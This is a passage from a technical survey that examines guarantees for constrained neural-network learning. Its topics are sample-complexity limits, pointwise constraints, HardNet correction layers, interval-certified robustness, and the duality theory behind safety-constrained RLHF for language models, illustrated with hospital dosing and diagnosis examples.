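4. The bump fills roughly 1/N of the cube, so its L^p norm is roughly its height times N^(−1/p). This produces the term 1/p.
5. A small network can produce the bump, but with bounded weights a narrow bump has to be low for the function to stay in the class. Its height is proportional to r^(α/(α+⌊L/2⌋)), which produces the other term.

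The guaranteed rate gets worse with depth because deeper networks can make steeper bumps. Grohs and Voigtlaender note that polynomials have no such gap between the rate that the number of coefficients suggests and the rate a learner can achieve. Low-degree polynomials cannot form a narrow bump, and a learner can achieve the full rate for the smooth functions that these polynomials approximate well.

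The limit also applies to neural operators, networks that take a whole function as input, such as the initial temperature at every point of a metal plate. These inputs have infinitely many dimensions, so the term in 1/d disappears. Grohs and colleagues prove that the rate is at most 1/p, and zero when the error is measured at the worst input.

All these limits come from the information in the samples, so even a learner with unlimited computing power and a perfect training oracle could not tell g from −g. The theorems therefore need no assumption such as P ≠ NP, and no faster algorithm can overturn them. By contrast, the 3-SAT algorithms that Anthropic and OpenAI released in October 2026 refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

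### Does a larger network still help?

Papers that apply constrained learning often argue that a larger network makes ν as small as needed. That holds for the closest network in the class, but the learner also has to find a good network from its data. For functions with α = 2, a network with four times as many weights can be 16 times as accurate. The table shows how many times larger the sample must be, at least, to guarantee the same improvement. It applies the limits above with d = 10 and L = 4, ignoring constants.

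| Measure of error | Fastest possible rate | Increase in samples |
|---|---|---|
| Worst input | N^(−0.05) | 10²⁴ times |
| Root-mean-square | N^(−0.55) | 155 times |
| Average | N^(−1.05) | 14 times |

These are minimum requirements, and the true ones may be higher. For the last two rows, Grohs and Voigtlaender prove that some method achieves a rate of about N^(−1/3). At that rate, the sample would have to grow about 4,000-fold. They do not show that the method is fast enough to use in practice.

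The result depends heavily on the choice of measure. The supervised bound defines ν as an average distance, so the last row applies and the theorem rules out relatively little. The definition of an ε-universal policy class requires closeness in every state, so the first row applies. If an argument relies on that definition and simply takes a larger network, training that network would require an impossible amount of data in the worst case.

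The hospital's problem also differs from the one in the theorem. It is harder because the hospital has patients' diagnoses rather than the outputs of the ideal constrained classifier, but easier because the hospital can use any classifier that meets the limit with a low error rate, not just the ideal one. The table is therefore only a rough guide to how much data the hospital would need.

### Are real tasks easier than the worst case?

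Grohs and Voigtlaender's limits are for a learner that knows only that networks approximate the function well. Real tasks may have more structure, such as a target that is smooth or depends on only a few of its inputs. Either property would rule out most hidden bumps.

Adcock and Dexter (2020) partially tested this in earlier experiments, reported in *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation*. They trained ReLU networks of many widths and depths on functions with known formulas and compared the networks with compressed sensing, which here means fitting a polynomial with few large coefficients. They usually used at most about 1,000 sample points and repeated each test on 20 random samples.

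One target was a very smooth function of eight variables, exp(−(cos x₁ + … + cos x₈)/64). The networks never got more than three digits correct, while compressed sensing got nearly eight with the same number of samples. The samples therefore contained enough information, and the hidden-bump argument cannot explain the networks' shortfall. Adcock and Dexter also prove that a specially designed network and training procedure can match compressed sensing on such functions by building the polynomials inside the network. This suggests that ordinary training caused the shortfall.

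The result supports the reply. With d = 8 and 1,000 samples, the fastest rate that the worst-case theorem allows would give a root-mean-square error of about 0.013, ignoring constants. The ordinary networks' error was roughly ten times smaller, and the error from compressed sensing was far smaller still.

But the advantage depended on choosing a method that suited the function. On a less smooth function of eight variables, compressed sensing had an error of about 2%, about five times that of the best networks. Someone who does not know a task's structure cannot tell in advance which method will exploit it.

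Greater capacity can only lower ν, but larger networks were not reliably better after training, either. On the smooth function, the best networks had between 1,000 and 100,000 weights, and among the wider architectures the deeper networks did worse. On a rapidly oscillating function of one variable, networks with 20 layers of 800 units reached the target training loss but had large spurious spikes between the samples.

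Solutions of constrained problems are often discontinuous, so the most relevant test may be the function that equals 1 where x₁ + … + x_d ≥ 0 and 0 elsewhere. A known construction approximates this step with a few nonzero weights, some of them very large. The trained networks never got more than two digits correct, and their accuracy fell as the number of inputs rose from one to four. Their weights stayed too small to match the construction, perhaps because they started near zero and the learning rate kept shrinking. Two digits can still be enough for a classifier, since a relative root-mean-square error of 1% on this function would put at most 0.02% of inputs on the wrong side of a 0.5 threshold.

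Adcock and Dexter caution that they tested only plain ReLU networks with a squared loss, and that some other designs would undoubtedly do better. Their targets were also noiseless formulas with at most eight inputs. The experiments show that some functions are much easier to learn than the worst case, but they are weak evidence about tasks like reading chest scans or controlling robots.

Relying on the reply also makes the original guarantee less attractive, because the guarantee then depends on structure that somebody has to establish for each task. Testing a finished network on new patients requires no such structure, so the hospital can do that without knowing how hard the best classifier is to learn.

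## Can a constraint be guaranteed on every input, not only on average?

Suppose the hospital also uses a network to choose drug doses. Some rule would give every patient a safe and effective dose, and the network's dose differs from that rule's by 0.1 mg on average. The network could match the rule for 999 of every 1,000 patients and give the other 100 mg too much. In general, if the average error is ν, the error can be as large as t on a fraction ν/t of the inputs. The bounds for supervised learning in earlier sections measure approximation error as an average, so they allow this kind of failure.

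A limit on expected cost has the same weakness, as the earlier example of language-model answers showed. If a fatal dose costs 10,000 and any other dose costs nothing, a limit of 1 on the average cost permits one death per 10,000 patients. Raising the cost of a fatal dose lowers the permitted death rate but does not bring it to zero.

### Constraints at almost every input

*Everywhere Learning*, which an earlier section mentioned for its duality bound, imposes the constraint on individual inputs instead:

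minimize E[ℓ₀(f(x), y)] subject to ℓ(f(x), y) ≤ 0 with probability one

Each input now has its own constraint, so there is a multiplier λ(x, y) for every possible example. The training problem has constraints and multipliers only for the examples in the sample. A model that satisfies the constraint on every input also satisfies it on any sample, so sampling can no longer rule out a feasible model, as it could with average constraints. But the sampled problem is too lenient, because it doesn't constrain inputs outside the sample.

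*Everywhere Learning* shows how much this can matter, using a problem with one parameter, θ. The loss is (θ − 1)², which is lowest at θ = 1, but θ must be at most x for every input x between 0 and 1. The solution is therefore θ = 0, with a loss of 1. A learner with N examples sets θ to the smallest x in its sample, which gives a lower loss than the constraint allows. As N grows, this error shrinks quickly if x is uniform, but hardly shrinks if small values of x are very rare. The table compares the uniform distribution with one in which the probability of an input below x is e^(1 − 1/x).

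| Examples | Error in the loss, uniform x | Error in the loss, small x very rare |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.19 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000002 | 0.13 |

With 10,000 examples from the second distribution, the learner chooses θ ≈ 0.098. This breaks the constraint on about one input in 10,000, yet the loss is 0.81 instead of 1. The few inputs that the sample missed determine the solution. Uniform convergence does not help, because the averages of the loss and of the constraint both converge at the usual rate.

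The problem is that the optimal multipliers put all their weight on x = 0, a point with probability zero, so λ is unbounded there. The paper proves that if the optimal multiplier is at most γ at every input, the sampled dual value is, with high probability, within 2ζ₀ + γζ of the true one, where ζ₀ and ζ are the sampling errors of the loss and the constraint. With this bound, no region of inputs affects the optimum far out of proportion to its chance of appearing in the sample.

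If the optimal multiplier is unbounded, one can cap it during training, which makes the problem easier to learn but allows some violations of the constraint. Capping it at γ is equivalent to replacing the constraint with a penalty of γ per unit of violation, averaged over the inputs. In the uniform version of the example, the solution is θ = 2/(2 + γ). With γ = 18, θ is 0.1 and the model breaks the constraint on 10% of inputs. Reducing that to 1% takes γ = 198, which also makes the second term of the sampling error bound eleven times as large.

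Even without a cap, the learned model is guaranteed to meet the constraint only on a fraction 1 − ζ_I of new inputs, where ζ_I is another uniform convergence error. With 50,000 examples and a VC dimension of only 10, the earlier VC formula gives a ζ_I of about 5%, and for a large network it gives no guarantee. A proof based only on samples can establish little more than a small failure rate. Even if a network fixed in advance meets the constraint on 50,000 random examples, one can be 95% confident only that it fails on fewer than about one input in 17,000. The learned model's guarantee also doesn't limit how large the remaining violations can be.

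### How close must a network be to the convex hull?

The result for neural networks again compares the network class with its closed convex hull. For every function in the hull, some network must be within ν₀ of it on average and within ν at almost every input. If the losses are convex, and the main loss strongly so, the duality gap is at most

Mν · E[λ] + Mν₀

where λ is the optimal multiplier of a problem whose limits are tighter by Mν. The pointwise condition is necessary because a network that is close on average could still break the constraint somewhere. It is also much harder to satisfy, as the earlier counts of parameters for worst-case and average error suggest.

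*Everywhere Learning* argues that classical universal approximation results ensure such a condition for sufficiently wide networks. But widening the networks also enlarges the hull. An average of 100 networks with one hidden layer is a network 100 times as wide, so the class must approximate networks much larger than its members. If the weights can be arbitrarily large, the hull includes networks of every width, and no class of fixed size can be close to all of them. As with average constraints, the proof only requires that some network be close to the solution of the tightened problem, but nobody can check in practice whether one is.

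Primal recovery is still a problem. The paper claims that at least one minimizer of the Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers meets the constraint on all training examples. The earlier counterexample with models X, Y and Z contradicts this too. Suppose there are two equally common inputs, the output must not exceed 0, and the loss is a tenth of the squared output. X outputs 1 and −1 on the two inputs, Y outputs −1 and 1, and Z outputs −3 on both. Multipliers of zero are again optimal, and the only minimizers there are X and Y, each of which violates the constraint on one input.

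In the paper's experiment, a classifier predicts whether a workflow of several cooperating AI agents will solve a coding task from HumanEval or MBPP, two sets of programming problems. The training data contain far fewer examples from HumanEval than from MBPP. One version minimizes the average cross-entropy loss, and the others also require the loss on every example to stay below a limit. Results are averages over ten random seeds.

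As the theory predicts, the HumanEval examples received larger multipliers. With the multipliers capped at 1, the loss on HumanEval tests was 11.2% lower than with ordinary training, and accuracy was 10.0% higher. On MBPP, the loss rose by 41.1% but accuracy fell by only 0.7%, because most of the extra loss came from predictions that were less confident but still correct. Without a cap, nearly all test losses were below 1.5. This improves the worst cases but does not guarantee correct answers, since at a loss of 1.5 the classifier gives the true outcome a probability of only 22%.

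A pointwise limit on prediction errors can also be impossible to meet. If the same workflow sometimes solves a task and sometimes fails, the classifier must keep the loss below the limit for both outcomes. Its best option is to predict 50%, which gives a loss of 0.69, so no classifier can meet a lower limit. Ambiguous scans cause the same problem for the hospital's diagnoses. A maximum dose is different because whether the network stays within it depends only on the patient's record and the network's output.

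### What happens between the training points?

A network can satisfy a constraint at every training point and break it everywhere else. Suppose a network has two outputs that are meant to be probabilities, so they must sum to 1. The training targets are (1, 0) at x = 0 and (0, 1) at x = 1. The functions 1 − x and x² fit both points exactly, but at x = 0.5 the outputs are 0.5 and 0.25, which sum to 0.75.

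The preprint *Constraint Unlearnability in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) argues that violations are nearly unavoidable when the constraint is an equation. It considers networks with more weights than training examples and with analytic activation functions such as GELU, which have a convergent power series around every point. The amount by which such a network violates the equation is then also an analytic function of the input, so it is either zero everywhere or nonzero at almost every input. The same holds when the input is fixed and the weights vary. At any new input, some network that fits the training data violates the equation, so if all the networks that fit the data form one connected set, almost all of them violate it there. The preprint concludes that gradient descent from a random start almost surely ends at a network that violates the constraint almost everywhere.

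The last step has a gap. The preprint shows that gradient descent almost surely avoids the exceptional networks after any finite number of steps, then assumes that the same is true of the limit. This does not follow, because repeatedly halving a random number, for example, gives a result that is almost surely nonzero after every step but has a limit of zero.

For outputs that must add up to 1, we can work out what happens. Suppose the last layer is linear and training minimizes the squared error. Let u be the sum of the two outputs' weight vectors and β the sum of their biases. At an input whose hidden features are φ(x), the outputs miss the constraint by

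e(x) = u·φ(x) + β − 1

Very small gradient steps reduce |u|² + (β − 1)² at a rate proportional to the sum of e² over the training points, so the reduction stops once e is zero at those points. With more features than examples, u can still have a component that doesn't affect e at any training point but causes violations elsewhere. If the hidden features are fixed, a random start will almost surely leave such a component, so the preprint's conclusion is right in this case. But weight decay, a standard penalty that shrinks weights during training, shrinks u to zero if it applies to the last layer's weights. If it doesn't apply to the biases, β then approaches 1. As long as the features stay bounded, the outputs add up to 1 at every input in the limit, even if the hidden layers are training too.

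This is consistent with the preprint's theorem, because a network trained with weight decay usually does not fit its data exactly, but it does make "unlearnable" too strong a word for ordinary training. The theorem also counts a violation of one part in a billion as a failure, and it does not cover ReLU networks or inequalities such as a maximum dose, which a network can satisfy by a margin. The theorem still supports the weaker conclusion that fitting the data gives no assurance about a constraint at other inputs. Engineers avoid the problem for probabilities by adding a softmax layer, which divides positive numbers by their total, so the outputs add up to 1 whatever the weights are.

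### Building the constraint into the network

Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, extend this idea to other constraints. They add a final layer that corrects any output that breaks a limit, and they train the network with the layer in place. The main version handles constraints of the form

b_low(x) ≤ A(x) y ≤ b_high(x)

where y is the vector of outputs. Each row of the matrix A defines a weighted sum of the outputs, and the weights and limits may depend on the input. If the network's raw output is f, the layer returns

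P(f) = f + A⁺ [ReLU(b_low − Af) − ReLU(Af − b_high)]

Here ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹ is the pseudoinverse of A.

For example, suppose the hospital's network chooses doses of two drugs that interact. Their total must not exceed 2 mg per kilogram of body weight, and the first drug must not exceed 80 mg. For a patient who weighs 50 kg, the network's raw output is 70 mg of the first drug and 50 mg of the second. The layer then works as follows:

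1. It calculates the quantities with limits. The total is 120 mg, and the first dose is 70 mg.
2. It measures how far each one is outside its limits. The total is 20 mg too high, and the first dose is within its limit.
3. It multiplies these excesses by A⁺. Since AA⁺ is the identity matrix, the resulting change lowers the total by exactly 20 mg and leaves the first dose alone.
4. It returns 70 mg and 30 mg.

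The nearest permitted pair would have been 60 mg and 40 mg. Finding the nearest permitted point generally requires solving an optimization problem for every input, whereas this formula takes only a few matrix operations.

The guarantee does not depend on approximation, estimation or optimization error. Even a network with random weights would satisfy both limits for every patient. These errors still affect how good the doses are.

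A correction layer could in principle make the network less expressive, but Min and Azizan prove that theirs keeps universal approximation. Let g be a target function that satisfies the constraints. The raw output f can exceed a limit only by as much as the constrained quantity differs between f and g, because g does not exceed it. Falling below a lower limit works the same way. The correction is therefore never much larger than the original error, and

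|g − P(f)| ≤ (1 + 2‖A⁺‖‖A‖) |g − f|

where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. If A varies continuously over a closed and bounded set of inputs, the factor in brackets has a finite maximum K. A network whose raw output is within ε/K of the target is thus within ε after correction, and the usual theorem guarantees that such a network exists.

For the two drugs, K is about 6.2, so a raw error of 1 mg could become at most 6.2 mg. K can be far larger if two constraints are nearly the same. It is about 800 for limits on y₁ + y₂ and y₁ + 1.01y₂, for example.

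As with the classical theorem, training may not find a suitable network, and the layer can make training harder. If the raw doses for the 50 kg patient are 90 mg and 50 mg, both limits apply and the layer returns 80 mg and 20 mg. Any small change to the raw doses gives the same corrected doses, so the gradient for that patient is zero. In one of Min and Azizan's demonstrations, a network trained on a single example got stuck in a similar way. Adding a second example or raising the learning rate tenfold fixed it. They consider such cases rare when training uses batches of data, and suggest first training for a few epochs without the layer.

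### Which constraints can the layer handle?

The formula requires that, for every input, some output satisfies the limits, and that the rows of A are linearly independent. A can therefore have at most as many rows as there are outputs, though each row can have both a lower and an upper limit. This is a serious restriction even for two drugs. Suppose the same raw doses, 70 mg and 50 mg, are for a child who weighs 30 kg. The total must fall by 60 mg, and the layer subtracts all of it from the second drug, leaving a dose of −10 mg. Ruling out negative doses of the second drug would require a third row, but A can have only two.

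A constraint is convex if every point between two permitted outputs is also permitted. For other convex constraints, Min and Azizan propose using an optimization solver to move the output to the nearest permitted point. This never increases the distance to a target that meets the constraints, so universal approximation holds here too. The earlier requirement that a drone pass to the left or right of a tower is not convex, because the tower is halfway between the two safe routes.

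They tested the matrix version in three settings. In the first, a network learned a function of one variable from 50 points between −1.2 and 1.2, with known constraints that applied from −2 to 2. An ordinary network violated the constraints by up to 3.16 and had a mean squared error of 1.85. HardNet had no violations and an error of 0.16. It was more accurate because the constraints stayed close to the true function where there were no data. When the training points covered the whole range, HardNet was slightly less accurate than the ordinary network (0.06 versus 0.04), but the ordinary network still violated the constraints by up to 0.73.

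In the second test, networks learned to solve optimization problems with 100 variables, 50 equations and 50 inequalities. A conventional solver reached an average objective of −14.28, where lower is better, in about 1.2 seconds. HardNet reached −14.10 in 7 milliseconds and satisfied the constraints. DC3, an earlier method that corrects outputs with repeated gradient steps, also satisfied the constraints but reached only −12.57.

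The third test was to steer a simulated vehicle past two elliptical obstacles. The safety condition used a control barrier function h, which is positive in the safe region and falls to zero at its edge. The vehicle stays safe if h never decreases faster than αh, for some constant α > 0, because the permitted rate of decrease shrinks to zero at the edge. For a vehicle whose equations of motion are known, this condition is a linear constraint on its acceleration.

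| Method | Cost of the route | Largest total violation |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed controller with a safety correction | 948 | 0 |
| Ordinary network | 422 | 158 |
| Network trained with a penalty | 480 | 6.9 |
| HardNet | 519 | 0 |

HardNet's cost was therefore much lower than the hand-designed controller's and about 8% higher than the penalty method's. The barrier condition is stricter than avoiding a collision, and the penalty method's routes also appeared to miss the obstacles. The test used two constraints, the most the formula allows for a network with two outputs (linear and angular acceleration), so a third obstacle would have required a different method.

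HardNet replaces assumptions about the function class with the assumption that someone can write the constraint as a formula of the input and output. A maximum dose by weight can be written this way, although the layer will enforce the wrong limit if a nurse enters the wrong weight. The vehicle's safety similarly depends on correct equations of motion. The 8% limit on diagnostic errors cannot be written this way because it depends on the true diagnoses.

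### Proving robustness with intervals

Some constraints are hard to build into a layer because they relate the network's outputs at many inputs. Robustness, for instance, requires that small changes to a scan never change its diagnosis. One can instead train a network and then try to prove that it satisfies the constraint.

The simplest method is interval arithmetic. It replaces each pixel with a range of possible values and calculates the range that each unit in the network can then take. If the lowest possible score for the correct diagnosis is above the highest possible score for every other diagnosis, no permitted change to the image can alter the result. The calculation can overestimate a range but never underestimate it, so a successful proof is reliable, but the proof can fail even when no permitted change would alter the result.

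The overestimate depends on how the network represents a function. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) equals x, so its true range is 0 to 1. Interval arithmetic gives a range of 0 to 2 for the first term and 0 to 1 for the second. Because it treats the two terms as independent, it gives a range of −1 to 2 for their difference. It would give the correct range for a network that computed the same function as ReLU(x).

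The classical approximation theorem is therefore not enough, since the network it supplies could be accurate and robust but impossible to certify with interval arithmetic. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader and colleagues, 2019) solves this problem for ReLU networks, and *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends the result to most common activation functions. For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded set and any δ > 0, there is a network for which interval arithmetic gives lower and upper bounds within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f on every box of inputs. If the box is a single point, this is the classical theorem. So whenever a robust classifier exists, there is also a network that matches its classifications and can be proved robust with interval arithmetic.

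The proof builds the network from units that approximate step functions and combines them into indicator functions for small regions. The network's size grows exponentially with the number of input variables. A grid with ten cells along each side has ten billion cells for ten variables, and a scan has thousands of variables.

Wang and colleagues also prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient general construction exists, because step functions can encode logic. For inputs X and Y that are 0 or 1, a unit that outputs 1 when X + Y − 1.5 is positive computes "X and Y", and replacing 1.5 with 0.5 gives "X or Y". A network can thus output 1 exactly when a given logical formula is true. Knowing the network's maximum to within less than 1/2 reveals whether the formula can ever be true, which is an NP-complete problem. The minimum similarly reveals whether the formula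 can ever be false.

Assuming coNP is not contained in NP, there is no efficient general way to convert a robust network into one that is provably robust. If an efficient method could turn any network into an equivalent one with accurate intervals, a single interval calculation would answer both questions for any formula. The 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 do not contradict this assumption.

*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that for a one-dimensional dataset of three points, no feed-forward ReLU network of any shape is "completely provably robust" with intervals. A network with one hidden layer can be completely robust on such data, but intervals cannot prove it. This is compatible with the theorem of Wang and colleagues, in which the network is chosen after the allowed error δ is fixed.

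### How good are certified networks in practice?

Certified training tries to find such networks by making the interval bounds part of the loss. For each training image, it calculates the worst loss that the intervals allow within a given radius, such as a change of up to 2/255 of the brightness range in every pixel. This overestimates the true worst loss. Ordinary adversarial training searches for a harmful change and may miss the worst one, so it underestimates the loss. The best current methods combine the two. SABR calculates intervals for a smaller box around a harmful example, and MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the interval loss and the adversarial loss.

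Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, note that networks produced by certified training generally perform far worse than conventional ones on unaltered images. Each training method has settings that trade accuracy on these images against certified accuracy, the share of test images the network classifies correctly with a proof of robustness. Earlier papers usually compared a single setting per method, and Kaulen and colleagues found that much of the reported progress depended on which settings researchers had chosen to publish. They searched for each method's best trade-offs, using a similar computing budget for each, and often found settings that beat the published ones on both measures.

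After this retuning, recent advances were much smaller than earlier papers had suggested, especially for larger radii. No method was best in every case. SABR generally did better where accuracy on unaltered images was high, and MTL-IBP gave stronger certified robustness.

The theorem of Wang and colleagues implies that this trade-off is not inherent in interval proofs, provided that an accurate robust classifier exists and the network can be as large as necessary. Current training methods do not find such networks, and the theorem does not show whether the shortfall comes from the size of the networks, the data or the training. In certified training, as in constrained learning, a suitable network may exist without anyone being able to find it.

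A certificate also covers only the region around one image, not every possible input. Certified accuracy is an average over a test set, so estimating it for future patients again depends on sampling. The hospital could run the proof on each new scan. A successful proof would show that no small change to the scan could alter the network's diagnosis, but the diagnosis could still be wrong.

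## Do guarantees for language-model alignment rest on the same assumption?

A correction layer needs a formula for the limit it enforces, and nobody has a formula for harmful text. Developers who want to constrain a language model therefore train another network to score the safety of its responses, and they require a minimum average score. Most of the theory behind this approach again assumes an ideal class, because it treats the model as a distributional policy, which can assign any probabilities to the possible responses, whether or not a network could produce those probabilities.

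The usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts from a reference model π_ref that can already follow instructions. Two networks trained on people's comparisons score each response y to a prompt x: a reward model r(x, y) for helpfulness and a safety model g(x, y) for harmlessness. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, write the constrained problem as

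maximize E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to E[g(x, y)] − E_ref[g(x, y)] ≥ b

E averages over responses from the trained policy π, and E_ref over responses from the reference model π_ref. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π/π_ref) over the policy's responses, measured in nats. The weight β sets how strongly the objective penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model. The constraint requires the average safety score to rise by at least b.

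The constraint applies to an improvement in the safety score because comparisons determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding 3 to every safety score for one prompt would not change any predicted comparison, so an absolute threshold could be arbitrary. Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023) does use an absolute threshold, but it also collects labels that mark each response as harmful or harmless, which give the score a meaningful zero.

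Safe RLHF alternates between small updates to the language model and updates to the multiplier. Li and colleagues point out that this alternation has no last-iterate guarantee even for distributional policies, because the updates can circle the optimum, as in the earlier bilinear example. Huang and colleagues and Li and colleagues both tested their methods on the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model with the reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project, so both sets of results depend on the same scoring networks.

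### A formula for the ideal policy

Let h = g − E_ref[g] − b, so that the constraint becomes E[h] ≥ 0. For a multiplier λ, the combined score of a response is S = r + λh, and the Lagrangian is E[S] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref). Now define the policy

π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(S(x, y)/β) / Z_λ(x)

where Z_λ(x) is the sum of the numerator over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this definition into the Lagrangian gives

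L(π, λ) = β E[ln Z_λ(x)] − β KL(π ‖ π_λ)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is zero if π equals π_λ and negative otherwise, so π_λ is the only maximizer. The dual function is therefore D(λ) = β E[ln Z_λ(x)], and the dual problem is to minimize it over λ ≥ 0.

This function is easy to minimize. Its slope is the average of h under π_λ, which shows whether that policy meets the constraint. Its curvature is the average variance of g under π_λ, divided by β, and this cannot be negative, so D is convex. With one constraint, D depends on a single variable, however large the language model is. The duality gap is zero under Slater's condition, because distributional policies can be averaged response by response and the KL term is convex.

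The KL term also removes the ties that made primal recovery difficult. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses. Response A has reward 1 and safety 0, response B has reward 0 and safety 1, and the reference model picks each half of the time. The average safety must be at least 0.9. With β = 0.1, the formula gives B a probability of

1 / (1 + e^((1 − λ)/0.1))

which is exactly 90% at λ = 1.22. Every other policy has a lower Lagrangian at that multiplier, so maximizing it cannot return an unsafe alternative. If β is very small, though, the tie almost comes back. With β = 0.01 the right multiplier is 1.022, and lowering it to 1 cuts the share of B from 90% to 50%.

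### Finding the multiplier before training

Huang and colleagues use the formula to avoid alternating updates. Their method has three steps:

1. Sample responses from the reference model and score each for reward and safety.
2. Estimate D from these scores and find the λ that minimizes it.
3. Train the language model once, with λ fixed, on the combined score r + λg.

The second step doesn't train a language model, and the same scores can be reused for other values of b and β. The third step uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses without a separate reinforcement learning stage.

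Huang and colleagues tested this on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which has about 27,000 training and 3,000 test comparisons. For the first step, they drew 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They then chose eight safety margins between −1.4 and 5.4, calculated λ for each, and trained a model with each λ. On test prompts, the measured improvements in safety closely followed the predictions from the dual function, and they describe the constraints as nearly satisfied. This is direct evidence that a 7-billion-parameter network can come close to the ideal policy's average score. The remaining gap still matters if the margin is a hard requirement, because the method does not correct λ after training.

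The number of responses per prompt mattered more than the number of prompts. The estimate of λ stabilized at around 600 prompts, but it was too high with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, especially for large margins. This is because the samples are reweighted to approximate the ideal policy, and reweighting 128 samples can produce a distribution at most ln 128 ≈ 4.9 nats from equal weights. If the ideal policy is 20 nats from the reference model, a response typical of it appears only about once in e²⁰ samples, or once in 485 million. The estimate of λ would then be little evidence about the policy it is meant to produce.

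*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies the same duality while a model generates text, without retraining it. Updating the multiplier λ until it converges would take too much computation at that stage, so the method approximates λ.

### How much does the network lose?

The formula for the Lagrangian also shows that, at a multiplier λ, the best network falls short of the ideal maximum by exactly βκ, where κ is the smallest value of KL(π_θ ‖ π_λ) that any weights θ can reach. The dual value for networks, D_net, therefore lies between P* − βκ and P*, with κ measured at the multiplier that is optimal for networks. With β = 0.1 and κ = 2 nats, the error in the optimal value is at most 0.2.

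The effect on safety can be much larger. Pinsker's inequality implies that the average safety scores of π_θ and π_λ can differ by up to √(κ/2) times the range of the score. To guarantee a difference of at most 1% of the range, κ must be no more than 0.0002 nats for the whole response. The divergence adds up over tokens (words or word fragments), so a 200-token response allows an average of only a millionth of a nat per token. At 0.01 nats per token, κ is 2 and the bound doesn't rule out any safety score. This is a worst case, because a network that only words things differently from the ideal policy also has a positive κ but may be just as safe.

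Iterative methods train the language model close to the optimum for the current λ, measure its safety, adjust λ and repeat. If the network is less safe than the ideal policy would be, they raise λ, a correction the one-shot method doesn't make. In theory, an iterative method finds an optimal constrained policy up to a parametrization gap, provided that each training run finds nearly the best weights. Li and colleagues note that finding those weights is still a non-convex problem and that practical methods solve it only approximately, so the guarantee again depends on the oracle assumption from reinforcement learning.

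Iteration also takes a lot of compute, because every change in λ requires training the language model further. Huang and colleagues add that one earlier iterative method allowed λ to become negative. A negative λ rewards unsafe responses whenever the model is safer than required, so the method can end up solving a different problem from the intended one.

*L3Ms* (Dhillon, Shi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the multiplier updates with a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that grows steeply as the model approaches a limit. However, training still has to find weights that meet the limits.

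### Optimistic updates

Li and colleagues keep the alternating updates but make them optimistic. In each round, the algorithm first makes a provisional update of the policy and the multiplier using information from the previous round, then uses the provisional values to make the actual update. For distributional policies, they prove that a measure of the distance from the optimum shrinks by a constant factor ρ < 1 per round. The guarantee covers the last iterate, so there is no need to average or choose randomly among saved models.

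The factor ρ can be close to 1. With the suggested step sizes and one constraint, ρ is at least 3R/(3R + β), where R is the largest possible score. For R = 10 and β = 0.1, this lower bound is 0.997, so reducing the error tenfold may take about 690 rounds. Each round requires an exact maximization over all distributions.

In an example illustrating the method, two responses have rewards of 1 and 0, and the policy may choose the first at most 30% of the time. With a step size of 0.6, ordinary updates kept oscillating, while the optimistic ones converged.

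In the Alpaca experiment, Li and colleagues used an optimistic update for the multiplier, replacing the current gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. They trained the language model itself with PPO, the standard algorithm for RLHF, so the run only approximated the method in their theorem. The optimistic version met the safety constraint in training, and it had higher reward and safety scores on evaluation than the ordinary version. But they had chosen large step sizes to make ordinary training unstable. The experiment shows that optimism helps under those conditions, but it didn't compare optimism with a well-tuned ordinary run.

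Their theorem for networks guarantees that the last iterate is near the best network in the class. It assumes that the set of allowed weights is convex, but the proof uses the stronger assumption that the set of policies is convex. For that to hold, averaging the response probabilities of any two networks in the class would have to give the response probabilities of another network in the class.

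A convex set of weights does not ensure this. The robot that had to use the same probability u at both doors could choose any u from 0 to 1, but no value of u gives the same behavior as a coin toss between always going on and always turning back. So the result for networks still depends on an idealized class.

### The least likely response

Li and colleagues also assume full support, meaning that the reference model gives every response a probability of at least some p_min > 0. This is true for ordinary language models, because their output softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. The difficulty is that p_min can be very small.

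With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000²⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁰¹ possible responses of 200 tokens. Their probabilities add up to at most 1, so p_min cannot exceed 10⁻⁹⁰¹. A real model's p_min would be far smaller, because the model puts most of the probability on sensible text.

Two parts of the theory use this number. One is a limit on the sum of the multipliers,

(2/ξ)(R + β ln(1/p_min))

where ξ is the Slater margin. The logarithm turns 10⁹⁰¹ into about 2,075. With R = 10, β = 0.1 and ξ = 1, the limit is therefore about 435, compared with 20 if one ignores the second term. It grows in proportion to the length of the response, which makes it loose but not meaningless.

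The argument for the limit requires only the KL divergence between the reference model and some policy that meets the constraint with margin ξ, not p_min. If that divergence is 20 nats, the sum of the multipliers is at most (2R + 20β)/ξ = 22. A developer could estimate the divergence by training one deliberately cautious model.

The other part is the residual error for networks, and here the effect is fatal. The error contains a term that grows like

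3R · C · ε / p_min²

where ε is the average error in each update of the weights and C measures how strongly the weights affect the log-probabilities. With C = 1 and R = 10, keeping this term below 1 requires ε to be smaller than 10⁻¹⁸⁰³. The smallest positive number that a computer can store in the usual 64-bit format is about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴. The theorem then multiplies the error by 2/(1 − ρ), which is at least 600 in the earlier example.

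Li and colleagues allow the set of responses to be restricted, for example by filtering out unlikely tokens. But even with only two possible tokens at each position, 1/p_min² would still be at least 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰.

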